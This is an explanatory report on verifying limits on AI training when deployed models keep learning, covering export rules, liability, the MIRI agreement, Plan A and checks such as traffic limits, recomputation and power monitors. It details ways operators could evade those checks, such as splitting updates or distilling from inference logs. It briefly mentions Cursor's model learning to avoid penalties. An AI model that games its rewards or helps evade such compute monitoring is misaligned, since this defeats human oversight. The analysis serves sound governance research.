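That calculation assumes that updates are counted cumulatively, which the conditions did not state. An operator might have claimed that each update was a separate fine-tuning run, well below 25%, or that the latest version had become the new "original" model. Either interpretation would have allowed daily learning to continue indefinitely. The conditions also did not mention inference that produces training data, so a company could have generated rollouts abroad without restriction and used them to train a model at home.

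BIS checked compliance mainly through records. Companies had to report their chips twice a year, log the use of fine-tuning tools, keep records for five years and cooperate with audits. A count of chips does not show whether they are being used to train or run a model. Proposals for international agreements have the same problem.

The rule never took practical effect. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. Older restrictions on exporting advanced chips to China and some other countries did not depend on the rule, but they mainly concern who may receive the hardware and contain no 25% allowance for fine-tuning. The rule's conditions are therefore a useful example of how a government once set limits, but operators cannot treat them as current permission.

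### Who is liable when use changes the model?

The laws above mostly assign duties before anyone is harmed. Wilf-Townsend, a law professor at Georgetown University, asks who should be liable afterward. In his example, a developer takes effective precautions against racial discrimination in its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent unintentionally changes the model by using it for some time, and it begins to discriminate illegally against clients.

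Each of the three is a plausible candidate. The agent's use caused the change, but the agent probably could not have foreseen or detected it. The developer understands the model best but did not decide how this copy would develop. The software company chose to adapt the model to an industry whose rules and risks it should know. Wilf-Townsend does not choose among them. He argues more broadly that AI laboratories are convenient targets for regulation because they understand and control their models. Learning in use would transfer some of that control to people who understand the models much less. He is more confident about a user who deliberately changes a model to break the law, though such users may be hard to find or unable to pay damages.

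The argument is less persuasive when the model runs on a company's servers, because users can then influence the model without controlling it. Cursor's users influence Composer through their reactions, but only Cursor could correct the reward when the model learned to avoid penalties. Much the same would apply if each insurance agent had a personal copy on the software company's servers. The company would have chosen to let the copy learn from the agent, and it could test the copy and restore an earlier version. The company would therefore be a better candidate for liability than the agent.

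If the weights are on the agent's own computer, Wilf-Townsend's concern is more serious, because the company may be unable to see or undo what the model has learned. But the company still designed the learning process and decided whether to switch it on by default. A court could reasonably hold the company responsible for foreseeable results of ordinary use, and hold users responsible for changes they make on purpose.

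The EU's high-risk rules would not fully resolve the insurance case either. They cover systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance. The software company would remain the provider if it had planned and assessed the learning and the system stayed within the declared limits. A change beyond those limits could be a substantial modification, and CERRE explains that a third party who makes one becomes the new provider. But an agent who used the tool as intended probably has not "made" a modification. If the law did treat the agent as having made one, the agent would be responsible for a new conformity assessment despite being the party least able to carry it out.

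This problem can arise without any change to the weights. The simulated customer service agent that began granting unreasonable refunds had stored what it learned as text, so the same question about liability could come up with the memory features that companies already sell. The answer may depend on logs and saved versions, which a court would need to establish whose actions changed the system. Wilf-Townsend points out that continuous monitoring of individual copies raises privacy concerns. An insurer's records, for example, would include details about its clients, so the evidence needed to assign liability could expose the people the law is meant to protect.

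## What are inference-only rules, and how would they be checked?

The American export rule relied mainly on companies' own records. Rival governments that agreed to stop training more powerful AI would want stronger evidence, because each would suspect the others of training in secret. Their checks would have to work even if the prover (the operator, who must show compliance) and the verifier (the party checking it) did not trust each other. Two proposals describe such a regime in detail. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft agreement in November 2025, and the AI Futures Project, known for its forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, released *AI 2040: Plan A* in July 2026.

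### What the MIRI agreement permits

The agreement lets member countries keep running existing models and limits training by the number of operations it takes. Scher and colleagues describe the thresholds as best guesses that negotiators would revise.

| Operations | Pre-training a new model | Training an existing model further |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² | Free | Free |
| 10²² to 10²³ | Needs approval | Needs approval |
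| 10²³ to 10²⁴ | Needs approval | Banned |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned | Banned |

To get approval for a training run, an operator must hand over the training code, give inspectors supervised access to the data and estimate the total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the facility must both agree in writing before the run begins. The run may use only techniques on an approved list. An international technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and order a pause. It can also grant exemptions for uses such as medical technology or self-driving vehicles.

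Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, must be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴, so smaller groups can stay outside the system. If inspectors can't establish what the chips in a declared facility are doing, the operator must switch them off.

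The agreement also bans research into more efficient training. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years at that pace, a training run of 10²⁴ operations would produce a model that takes 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations today, so the compute limits would do much less to restrict ability.

The draft has no clause specifically on learning after deployment, but its definitions cover much of it. It defines a training run as "any computational process that optimizes an AI's parameters", whether by gradients or by another search or learning method. This includes customer adapters, Cursor's five-hour updates and the gradient-free weight edits in the experiment by Fan, He and colleagues. Prompting does not count, so operators could use notes and retrieval freely, although Scher and colleagues want the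 technical body to watch for new prompting methods that make an old model much better.

The draft also doesn't say whether an operator must add up repeated small updates. The 70-billion-weight model in the earlier example used 4.2 × 10²¹ operations for each daily update. If each update counts as a separate run, none reaches 10²² operations, and the operator never has to report. If the updates are added together, the third needs approval and the 24th breaks the limit for existing models. The word "process" somewhat supports adding them up, since a scheduled series of updates is arguably a single process, but an operator would have a strong incentive to argue otherwise.

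### What Plan A permits

Plan A uses a story to recommend a policy. *Introducing Plan A*, an article on the blog Astral Codex Ten, calls it a road map and not a prediction. In the story, the United States and China agree to control AI development together, which delays superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) from 2030 to 2040. The essay *total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal that gives both countries time to become confident that their systems are safe, without fear that the other will race ahead.

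Plan A slows development instead of halting it. Its rules mainly concern specialised AI chips. *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, also from Astral Codex Ten, points out that one H100 costs about $40,000, so ordinary phones and laptops don't contain anything like it. Plan A also aims to slow progress in training methods while still keeping the public informed about how developers train their models, whereas MIRI would prohibit the most relevant research and its publication.

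In clusters restricted to inference, operators may run only approved programs with approved weights. If a deployed model learns by changing its weights, even slightly, its operator would need approval for the new version. The restriction on weights does not cover notes and retrieved documents, which reach the model as ordinary input.

People working on how to verify the plan have also discussed limiting the data that enters a cluster, because someone could train a model elsewhere and send in the updated weights. Cursor's inference clusters already receive new weights this way, for ordinary commercial reasons.

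### Limits on traffic between machines

The simplest check is for a verifier to restrict the connections between groups of chips and measure the traffic that crosses them. Connections within each group can stay fast, because a large model needs a group of chips that exchange data very quickly. During inference, each group holds a complete copy of the model and handles its own users' requests, so the groups exchange little data with each other. Ordinary large-scale training requires more traffic between groups, because they process different parts of the data and must combine their gradients after each step.

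Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, illustrate the difference with DeepSeek-R1, a model with 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradients take up 1.342 terabytes, and each group must both send and receive that amount. If a training step takes 10 seconds, the traffic is

2 × 1.342 × 10¹² / 10 ≈ 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes per second.

In inference, a group of 72 chips might process 10,000 tokens per chip per second. At two bytes per token, that requires

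72 × 10,000 × 2 ≈ 1.4 × 10⁶ bytes per second,

or roughly 190,000 times less.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin built a small prototype under MIRI's supervision to test this. They used four Nvidia A100 chips in two machines joined by an ordinary Ethernet link. A program on each machine counted the bytes that crossed the link, and a database collected the counts every 15 seconds.

| Work | Model | Traffic between nodes |
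|---|---|---|
| Training | Llama 3.1 8B; a Mixtral model with 3.7 billion weights | 2 to 3 GB per second |
| Training designed to communicate less | Llama 3.1 8B | Spikes of 150 to 200 MB per second |
| Answering in text | Llama 2 70B | About 10 kB per second |
| Generating images | Stable Diffusion XL | Peaks near 700 kB per second |
| Generating video | Wan2.2 | Below 1 MB per second |

The proposed limit for this set-up is 1 MB per second. The ordinary training run on Llama 3.1 8B moved more than 10 terabytes between the nodes, which would take about 116 days at that speed. Video needed less traffic than images because each clip took much longer to compute.

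The low-communication run is harder to rule out. It produced distinctive spikes and set off the alarm, but it moved only about 100 gigabytes in total, which a link limited to 1 MB per second could carry in 28 hours. For a model of this size, the limit would slow such training but not prevent it. Larger models are harder to train this way, and *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* puts the largest successful decentralised run at about 0.1% of frontier scale. That figure reflects what people have attempted so far, when most developers could use fast connections.

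The limit would also need adjusting for commercial services. The image test handled one request every two seconds and already came within 30% of the limit, and the 72-chip group in the DeepSeek calculation would exceed it with text alone. Loading a 70-billion-weight model at 1 MB per second would also take 39 hours. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest exceptions for occasional bursts, or a server that the verifier trusts to check the weights before sending them on at full speed.

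They are open about the prototype's other weaknesses:

- The monitoring software runs on the prover's own machines, so the prover could falsify the readings.
- The test used small models and slow connections, and left out common features of commercial inference such as stored key-value caches.
- Training that fits inside one group of chips does not cross the restricted link.
- Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference, and adapter training updates few weights. Neither needs as much traffic as full pre-training.
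- Traffic volume cannot show which model is running.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave reinforcement learning and adapters to future work. Their results therefore support limits on traffic as a check on large-scale pre-training, but provide little evidence about the smaller updates that deployed systems would use to keep learning. The first weakness is easier to fix. The engineering firm Amodo Design has built a prototype that limits traffic in separate network processors, so the prover's main computers would not have to do it.

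### Recomputing a sample of the work

A verifier can find out which model ran by repeating some of the work. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* and *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describe systems of this kind. For an inference-only rule, the procedure would be roughly as follows:

1. The prover and verifier agree on a list of approved weights and on the programs that may run them.
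2. Devices on the data centre's cables, called network taps, copy everything that enters or leaves a group of chips.
3. The prover keeps the full record, which contains business secrets and customers' data. The verifier receives only a signed hash of each part, a short fingerprint that would no longer match if the prover changed the record later.
4. The verifier chooses some parts of the record at random.
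5. The prover loads them into an isolated computer. It checks them against the hashes, runs the declared model on the recorded input and compares the result with the recorded output.
6. The isolated computer reveals the outcome in a format that both sides agreed on beforehand, and nothing else.

Random sampling keeps the cost down. If a fraction f of the recorded answers is false, and the verifier recomputes n of them, the chance of finding at least one false answer is

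1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

Suppose one answer in 1,000 came from weights that are not on the list. Recomputing 1,000 answers would give a 63% chance of catching at least one such answer, and recomputing 5,000 would give a 99.3% chance. The required sample size is the same whether the service produced a million answers or a billion. Rarer violations need larger samples, so the verifier has to decide how much undetected work would be harmless.

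The comparison also requires the model to give the same output twice. Computers round numbers slightly at each step, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the next token. The prover must either use software that fixes the order or record enough detail to reproduce it. The slowdown seems manageable, since making calculations reproducible reportedly reduces speed by about 5% at the AI company Thinking Machines.

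Trust in the isolated computer is a bigger problem. If the verifier supplies it, the prover will worry about leaks. Cankaya, a researcher who works on network taps, estimates that physical isolation could reduce hidden leaks to thousands of bits per second. At 1,000 bits per second, stealing a model with a trillion one-byte weights would take about 250 years, but a customer's message or a short description of a new training method could leak in seconds. If the prover supplies the computer, the verifier will worry that it reports false matches. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* proposes to address both concerns by repeating calculations on separate machines and cross-checking the machines against each other.

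Zero-knowledge proofs might eventually make the isolated computer unnecessary. These are cryptographic proofs that a calculation was done correctly, and they reveal nothing else about it. In one small experiment, producing such a proof took more than a million times as long as running the model. If the prover did this for one token in a billion, the proofs would use just 0.1% of the compute. Specialists have objected that a proof for one token may need to cover all the text before it, which would multiply the compute needed by 10,000 for a text of 10,000 tokens. *A system overview* treats these proofs as a fallback until they mature.

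Even a perfect match shows only that an approved model produced the recorded output. Someone could still use that output to train another model.

### Bounding each piece of work

Recomputation in this form requires someone to decide which programs count as inference, and a verifier who reads those programs may learn the prover's methods. Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a way around this. They ask the prover to divide all the traffic of a cluster into pairs, each consisting of an input x and an output y, so that

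- x is smaller than a fixed size,
- y is smaller than a fixed size, and
- a computer can produce y from x with less than a fixed amount of compute.

The programs and model weights stay frozen, so they are not part of x. The verifier only needs evidence that a fresh copy of the frozen system turns x into y within the limits, and doesn't need to know what the calculation does. If the system had used something it learned from earlier work to produce y, the fresh copy would give a different result unless x contained what the system had learned.

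The limits can be strict because inference needs little input. One of the paper's authors gives the example of a million-token text, which takes up about 2 megabytes. To reproduce the result of training on a trillion tokens, a fresh copy would need all of those tokens, about a million times as much data. Dividing the training into small steps wouldn't avoid this, because each step starts from the weights and optimiser state left by the previous one, and x would have to include them. For Llama 3 70B, they come to about 700 gigabytes by the figures given earlier, or 350,000 times the size of the million-token text.

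This test is more general than looking for gradients because it would also apply to training methods not yet invented. But the verifier must be sure that the record includes all the traffic, since an unrecorded connection could carry the missing data. The limits must also be high enough for legitimate services that need large inputs, such as hours of video, and every increase would let the prover carry more learning from one piece of work to the next. The proposal is promising, but in mid-2026 outside researchers were still working out whether it fully excludes training.

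### Wiping memory

A memory wipe removes anything a machine has built up since it last started from an approved state. The verifier cannot simply ask the prover to delete everything, because a dishonest prover might keep a copy. One method makes the machine prove that it has no room for one:

1. The prover takes a rack of chips out of service.
2. The verifier sends enough random data to fill all of its memory.
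3. The verifier asks for the data back. Random data can't be compressed, so the rack can return all of it only if it has overwritten everything else.
4. The prover reloads approved programs and weights from a server that the verifier has checked, and the rack goes back into service.

Wipes work best when combined with limits on traffic. A trillion-weight model with one byte per weight takes up a terabyte. A rack limited to 1 MB per second could send about 86 gigabytes between daily wipes, so it could not send a full set of changed weights before the next wipe. The protection is weaker if the changes compress well. At 1 MB per second, Cursor's compressed updates of a few gigabytes would take about an hour to send.

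So far, wiping is slow. In Amodo Design's first test, wiping a rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes of storage unwiped. Daily wipes at that speed would leave no time for customers, and even weekly wipes would take up a seventh of the rack's working time. People discussing the result have suggested keeping solid-state drives outside the racks, which would remove the unwiped storage and might reduce the time to about 43 minutes, or 3% of the day if the rack were wiped daily. Nobody appears to have demonstrated the faster wipe yet.

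### Accounting for compute

Compute accounting looks for work that the prover has left out, whereas the checks so far examine work that the verifier knows about. Under the MIRI agreement, each country registers the type, number and location of its chips and updates the register at least every 90 days. A verifier can then calculate total capacity by multiplying the number of chips by their top speed and the length of the period, subtract the work the prover has declared, and ask what the rest was used for.

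A facility with 10,000 H100s, each capable of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, could perform at most

10⁴ × (9.89 × 10¹⁴) × 86,400 ≈ 8.5 × 10²³ operations per day.

If the operator's records account for 99% of this, the unexplained 1% is 8.5 × 10²¹ operations per day. In 12 days, that adds up to 10²³, the agreement's limit for training an existing model. Accounting can therefore easily reveal a large hidden run, but it needs to be very accurate to catch small updates.

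Checking the accuracy of an operator's report is difficult because inference often leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle. An operator who reports unused capacity may be telling the truth, and power readings can help confirm it. The agreement would also let inspectors limit how fast the chips calculate or read from memory, which leaves less spare capacity to explain. Operators could not understate their computation by switching to less precise arithmetic, because the agreement's counting rule requires them to count every operation in full.

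Accounting for declared chips is useful only if there are few undeclared ones. Scher and colleagues expect that intelligence agencies would easily find data centres with 100,000 H100s and would probably find those with 10,000, but they think groups of fewer than 100 could be very hard to find. They also propose using sales records, whistleblower protections and up to 20 surprise inspections per country each year. The AI Futures Project's most optimistic estimate for Plan A is that only 0.1% of the world's compute would escape monitoring. If so, checks that slowed training in monitored data centres by a factor of 1,000 would make those data centres about as useful for secret training as the hidden chips.

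### Classifying workloads from telemetry

A verifier can also try to recognise training from telemetry such as power consumption, temperature, memory use and network activity. Ordinary training repeats the same cycle of forward pass, backward pass and update for days or weeks, whereas the load on an inference service rises and falls with user demand. The verifier first records telemetry from jobs already known to be training or inference, then uses it to build a classifier that estimates which type a new job is. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), whom Sarbakysh and Moskvin cite, have studied this approach.

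The classifier requires no access to weights or customers' data, but its results are only probabilities. Suppose a facility runs 10,000 jobs a day, of which 10 are training, and the classifier correctly labels 99% of the jobs of each type. It would probably flag all 10 training jobs along with about 100 inference jobs, so only about one alarm in 11 would be real. An alarm therefore couldn't prove a violation, but it could help a verifier choose which jobs to recompute.

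The classifier also depends on the examples used to build it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin note that developers use many chips for experiments, which may not look like either full-scale training or a commercial service. A prover with a reason to disguise training could make the patterns even less typical.

### How close are these checks to use?

None of the checks is ready for use between hostile governments. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report from Oxford, concludes that governments could verify rules on data centres within a few years if they make a serious effort. It describes special verification hardware in each data centre and a separate facility that both sides have inspected, where they could analyse confidential records.

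Basic engineering questions remain. *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* asks whether the light in a fibre-optic cable stays strong enough after a tap splits off part of it, and whether manufacturers could produce enough taps that can handle the traffic. It recommends starting with a demonstration in an existing inference-only data centre. The AI Futures Project itself says in *additional research for plan a* that much work remains.

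Scher and colleagues would rely on inspectors with continuous physical access until the controls they had hoped to build into the chips themselves are mature. The estimate they use puts secure versions two to five years away, and they found no significant progress in the year after it was published.

Even with better measurements, governments would have to decide what to do about a suspicious result. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* criticises Plan A for explaining in detail how governments would see all computing but not how they would make decisions together. MIRI's draft does set out a procedure, but it requires every member of the executive council to consent to a surprise inspection. The council at first consists of the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of its own facilities.

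## Which kinds of learning can be told apart from training?

Inspectors checking whether an operator is training a model first need a test for what counts as training. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists the split of compute between training and inference among the things governments could verify now or soon. That is plausible for a training run that fills a data centre for weeks. A system that learns in use is harder to classify, because its learning usually has some features of training but not others.

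### Six possible tests

Under the usual definition, training is computation that changes a model's weights to improve its behaviour. Six features could indicate training, but none matches the definition in every case.

A gradient test classifies a computation as training if it calculates how a loss would change with the numbers the model uses. Nearly all commercial training does this. However, the test would miss an experiment by Fan, He and colleagues, in which a model improved itself by editing its own weights while the researchers blocked every gradient. The test would also count some work that doesn't change the weights. An operator who compresses a document into a smaller key-value cache runs backward passes to adjust the cache, and a researcher may calculate gradients only to learn which words in a prompt influenced the answer.

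Under a weight test, a computation is training if the model's weights differ afterward. This is close to the definition of training but ignores the purpose of the change. For example, operators often round weights from two bytes to one to save memory, which changes nearly every weight but teaches the model nothing. A verifier who compares hashes would learn only that the two files differ. The parties would also have to agree on what counts as a weight, because there are borderline cases such as the matrix that a DeltaNet layer updates as it processes input.

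Under a persistence test, a computation would be training if something from the session remained afterward and affected later answers. A saved one-line note that prices are in cents would therefore count as training, while 128 gradient updates to a model's weights during the reading of a long text would not, provided the weights were then reset. The operator also controls when a session ends, so an agent could change its weights throughout a three-month project without this counting as training until someone closed the session.

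Under a pooling test, a computation is training if what the system learns from one user affects its answers to others. The test would include a support assistant that saves one customer's solution in a shared library and retrieves it for the next. It would exclude an adapter trained for a single customer. It could also exclude a very large training run, since a developer can train a model on problems the model wrote itself, with no users involved.

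A size test would count a computation as training if the retained state exceeds a set number of bytes. The cache for a very long text can be hundreds of times larger than an adapter, so any limit low enough to catch the adapter would also catch the cache. Even a very low limit would miss some changes to the weights. Fan, He and colleagues' model made its weight edits with short programs. Anyone with the original weights could in principle recreate the edited model by running the same program, so a two-kilobyte program would be enough to store a change to a model with 27 billion weights.

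Finally, a compute test would count an improvement as training if it took more than a set number of operations. Small updates can stay below any such limit. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites an estimate that fine-tuning typically takes less than 1% of the compute used for pre-training. Operators can also split a large run into smaller ones. Ansari describes an analysis by the research organisation RAND in which the 5.8 × 10²³ operations used to train the language model BLOOM could appear as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations each. The test also leaves out what a model gains from extra computation during use. Ansari's later paper, *Beyond Training* (2026), suggests that these gains could in some cases make up for a hundredfold reduction in training operations.

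The table shows the results of the tests for eight cases, using Llama 3 70B as the model. Retained state counts as large above one gigabyte, and compute counts as large above 10²² operations, the threshold at which the MIRI agreement begins to require approval.

| Case | Gradients | Weights change | Persists | Pooled | Large state | Much compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | No | No | No | No | No | No |
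| Notes file | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Retrieval | No | No | Yes | If shared | Seldom | No |
| Stored cache, 32,000 tokens | No | No | Yes | If shared | Yes | No |
| Test-time training, reset after each session | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Adapter for one customer | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| Daily pooled update | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | From the third day |
| Inference whose logs train a model elsewhere | No | No | No | No | No | Disputed |

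A retrieval library would need about 500 million tokens to exceed one gigabyte. The daily update is the one from the earlier example, summed over the days. The last row covers only the machine that runs inference.

The most useful combination is a change in weights that persists after the session. It covers the adapter and the daily update, and excludes notes, retrieval and ordinary caches. It also excludes test-time training with a reset, which seems reasonable if the operator actually resets the weights. But it misses what an operator could keep in an optimised cache, where a model's learning is stored without changing any weights, and it doesn't help with the reused logs.

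### When ordinary inference becomes training data

Suppose a company runs an approved model in an inspected data centre, where it answers customers' programming questions and logs each conversation. Six months later, a team in another country trains a new model on the best of those logs. The inspected machines did the same work they would have done if the company had deleted the logs, so no measurement of that work could have revealed the training. When the machines produced the answers, the company might not yet have decided what to do with them.

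The trainers don't need the inference machine to do anything extra. A policy gradient like Cursor's requires a situation, the model's action and a reward. The first two are the customer's request and the model's answer, which are already in the log. The reward can come from the customer's reaction, or from a program that runs the code later. If the trainers have a copy of the weights, they can calculate the gradient themselves. If they don't, they can train a different model to imitate the logged answers, which is called distillation. Ansari describes how a developer could use distillation to get around a compute threshold by training a large "teacher" model, never releasing it, and selling a smaller model that learned from its answers.

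This data centre would pass every check on an inference-only rule. Its traffic stays low because the answers go to customers anyway, and the company can copy them at a web server outside the data centre. Recomputation confirms that the approved model produced every answer. A memory wipe removes nothing important, and the operator has declared all the compute. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes network taps on every link between a data centre and the outside world. A verifier could use the resulting hashes to confirm what was sent, but not to learn who kept a copy or what they did with it.

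Recomputation gives the operator a good reason to keep the logs. The operator must be able to reproduce any answer the verifier selects, so someone has to store the original requests and answers until the verifier can no longer challenge them. Deleting them soon afterward would reduce the risk, but a secret copy made before then would leave no trace on the inference machines.

The training itself might still be detectable, depending on how much of the log it uses. Suppose the service processes a trillion tokens a day and the company trains a model with 70 billion weights on all of them. This takes

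6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10¹² = 4.2 × 10²³ operations per day,

which would keep about 12,300 H100 chips busy at 40% of their top speed. Intelligence agencies would probably find a data centre of that size. If the company keeps only the best 1% of the tokens, about 123 chips are enough. If it takes two days over each day's selection, it needs 62 chips but falls further behind the service every day. MIRI expects that groups of fewer than 100 chips could be very hard to find. Users' reactions make the selection cheap, so a large inspected service could supply valuable training data to a small hidden cluster.

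The company is most likely to be caught when it tries to use the new model. If it loads the new weights into an inspected data centre, their hash won't match any entry on the approved list. If it keeps the model on hidden chips, it can serve only a few customers. This makes the scheme much less attractive to a business, but may not deter a government that has few users to serve and wants a better model for a narrow purpose, such as finding security flaws.

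Counting the inference as training compute would not solve the problem, because every popular service would then exceed the limit. The service in the example uses 1.4 × 10²³ operations of inference per day whether or not anyone trains on the results. For similar reasons, according to *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, checking only the split between training and inference compute would probably not be enough to detect covert AI development.

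### How long each kind of state takes to transfer

Checks designed to catch secret training may also block an honest operator whose service learns openly. Traffic limits are the clearest example. Suppose a rack of chips can send and receive 10 MB per second, ten times the limit in Sarbakysh and Moskvin's prototype.

| What crosses the link | Size | Time at 10 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 tokens of notes, at two bytes each | 20 kB | 2 milliseconds |
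| A text of two million tokens | 4 MB | 0.4 seconds |
| A rank-16 adapter for Llama 3 70B | 414 MB | 41 seconds |
| A larger adapter | 1 GB | 100 seconds |
| A stored cache for 32,000 tokens | 5.3 GB | About 9 minutes |
| An update to a trillion weights, at one byte each | 1 TB | About 28 hours |

The one-gigabyte adapter is 50,000 times the size of the notes, and the full update is 1,000 times the size of the adapter. The limit would make it impractical to send a full update of every weight each day, because the next update would be due before the last one had arrived. The limit would hardly affect the other cases.

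A lower limit could not block adapters without also blocking the service. To stop a one-gigabyte adapter from crossing within a day, the verifier would have to set the limit below 11.6 kB per second. The 72-chip group in the earlier DeepSeek calculation needs about 1.4 MB per second for its answers alone, more than 100 times as much. Real services may need more than the two bytes per token assumed there. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* points out that chatbots stream their answers in small pieces, sometimes one token at a time, which reduces delay but adds a lot of extra data to each piece.

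Full updates are also harder to stop than they look in the table. At 10 MB per second, a compressed update of three gigabytes, like Cursor's, takes five minutes to send, which is less time than the cache for one long document takes. A verifier who knew only how many bytes were sent over the link could not tell the update from the cache.

### Why a verifier needs to know what the system remembers

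Recomputation gives more information than traffic does, but only if the verifier starts from the same state as the original system. In session t, a system with fixed weights θ receives an input x_t and has saved state s_(t−1) from earlier sessions. It produces an output and a new state:

(y_t, s_t) = F(θ, x_t, s_(t−1)).

Suppose an assistant has noted that a customer's prices are in cents. The customer asks for the total of an order listed as 1,250 and 750, and the assistant answers $20. A copy of the same model without the note might answer $2,000. The verifier would then suspect that an unapproved model had produced the first answer, although the operator did nothing wrong. If the operator declares the note as part of the input, the two answers match.

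The design in *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* applies this idea to one token at a time. The verifier picks a random output, and the prover must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts it well. A better prediction leaves less room to hide other information in the output. In standard information theory, a token with a predicted probability of p can carry at most −log₂ p bits of hidden information. At a probability of 99%, this limit is about 0.015 bits. If the verifier doesn't have the notes and gives the correct token a probability of only 1%, the limit rises to 6.6 bits, so undeclared memory would look much like hidden communication.

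The verifier also needs to know where the saved state came from. Otherwise, an operator could have an unapproved model write the notes on a hidden computer and declare them as ordinary memory. To prevent this, the operator can publish a hash of the state at the end of each session, and the next session must start from a state with the same hash. The verifier can then sample sessions at random and check that an approved model turned s_(t−1) into s_t in each one. If users edit their own notes, the hashes will no longer match, so the operator would have to record those edits as inputs too.

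This adds little work when the state is text. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), a prover can reproduce a model's outputs exactly without slowing the service, as long as the software avoids one type of addition whose order can vary. The record must include the chip model and, with most software, how many requests the chips were processing together. With sparse random sampling, tens to hundreds of ordinary processors could check a service of any size. Notes would be one more item in the record. At 20 kB per customer, notes for a million customers take up 20 GB, whereas rank-16 adapters would take up 414 TB.

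### Why a fixed list excludes personal adapters

Adapters cause a second difficulty, even for an operator who declares them. Under a rule like Plan A's, a cluster may run only weights from an approved list. If a provider has 10,000 customers who each retrain their adapter daily, they would create 10,000 new sets of weights every day, none of which could be on a list written beforehand. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* would also let a verifier list approved scaffolds, the programs that run around a model. An adapter could run in an approved scaffold and still be rejected because its weights are new.

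The verifier could instead treat the adapter as an input, like a notes file. In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues propose limiting the size of each input. Even a limit of 10 megabytes, enough for five million tokens of text, would exclude a rank-16 adapter. A one-gigabyte limit would allow the adapter but still exclude the 700 gigabytes of weights and optimiser state that an operator needs to continue training all of Llama 3 70B in the ordinary way.

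Such a limit would also stop an adapter from growing indefinitely. For Llama 3 70B, one gigabyte at two bytes per weight can hold an adapter of at most rank 38, however long the customer uses it. The base model would have to stay frozen, because the limit offers no protection if the operator can merge adapters into the model and start again. The ranks of merged adapters can add up, so 64 successive rank-16 adapters could change the smallest matrices in every possible direction (their full rank is 1,024), and 512 could do this for all the matrices. An operator who merged one adapter per day could therefore make a change as general as full training in about 17 months.

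A verifier could also recompute the adapter's training. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) presents AFTUNE, a system for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model and want evidence that the work was done. The company records intermediate results at the boundaries between groups of layers and gives the customer hashes of these results. Afterward, the customer chooses layers and training steps to check, and the system verifies that the recorded data match the hashes and that the company carried out those steps correctly.

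*ReplayAudit* (2026), a similar proposal, chooses which training steps to repeat by random sampling within groups. This matters for systems that learn slowly, because an older method, Proof-of-Learning, prioritizes the largest updates, so an operator who made many small ones might avoid close attention. Both could show that an adapter came from the declared data by the declared training method. The adapter would still be a new set of weights, so someone would have to decide whether to approve the training method instead of each adapter.

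### What a declared service could run

Power monitoring also works best when the permitted work contains no learning. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used an external coil to record 23.4 hours of the current that a GPU drew. Kimpson fitted a model only to the permitted work, idling and inference, so that any unfamiliar pattern would raise an alarm. The monitor flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows with prohibited training, including training that Kimpson had disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the monitor detected all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

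The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 monitors would raise about 27,000 false alarms a day, though one alarm is too few for a reliable estimate. A more serious problem for learning systems is that the monitor depends on a clean recording of the permitted work. If the operator trains a model during the recording, the monitor can miss later training without any sign that something is wrong. A service that legitimately uses test-time training or trains adapters on site would have to include gradient steps in its recording, which might also cause the monitor to miss later training.

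The next table assumes that the operator declares everything it does and wants to comply.

| Case | Traffic limit of 10 MB/s | Recomputation with a fixed list of weights | Daily memory wipe | Power monitor fitted to inference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long context | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the session ends first | Yes |
| Notes file | Yes | If declared as input | If stored elsewhere | Yes |
| Retrieval | Yes | If declared as input | If stored elsewhere | Yes |
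| Stored cache | Yes, with some delay | Yes, from the original text | Yes, if rebuilt | Yes |
| Test-time training with reset | Yes | If the update program is approved | Yes | Probably not |
| Adapter for one customer | Yes | No | Only if approved for reloading | Can run but not train |
| Daily pooled update | Only if compressed | No | Only if approved for reloading | Can run but not train |
| Inference whose logs train a model elsewhere | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

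Compute accounting would allow all eight, as long as the operator reports the work and stays within any limit on the total.

Recomputation with a fixed list comes closest to separating systems that keep their weights from systems that change them. It allows all the methods that rely on text and excludes both kinds of lasting weight change. With test-time training, the approved program can rebuild the temporary weights from the approved starting weights and the user's text, so the operator doesn't have to declare them separately. An ordinary stored cache can be rebuilt in a similar way, but an optimised cache depends on the gradient steps that produced it, so the verifier would have to repeat those steps or accept the finished cache as a very large input.

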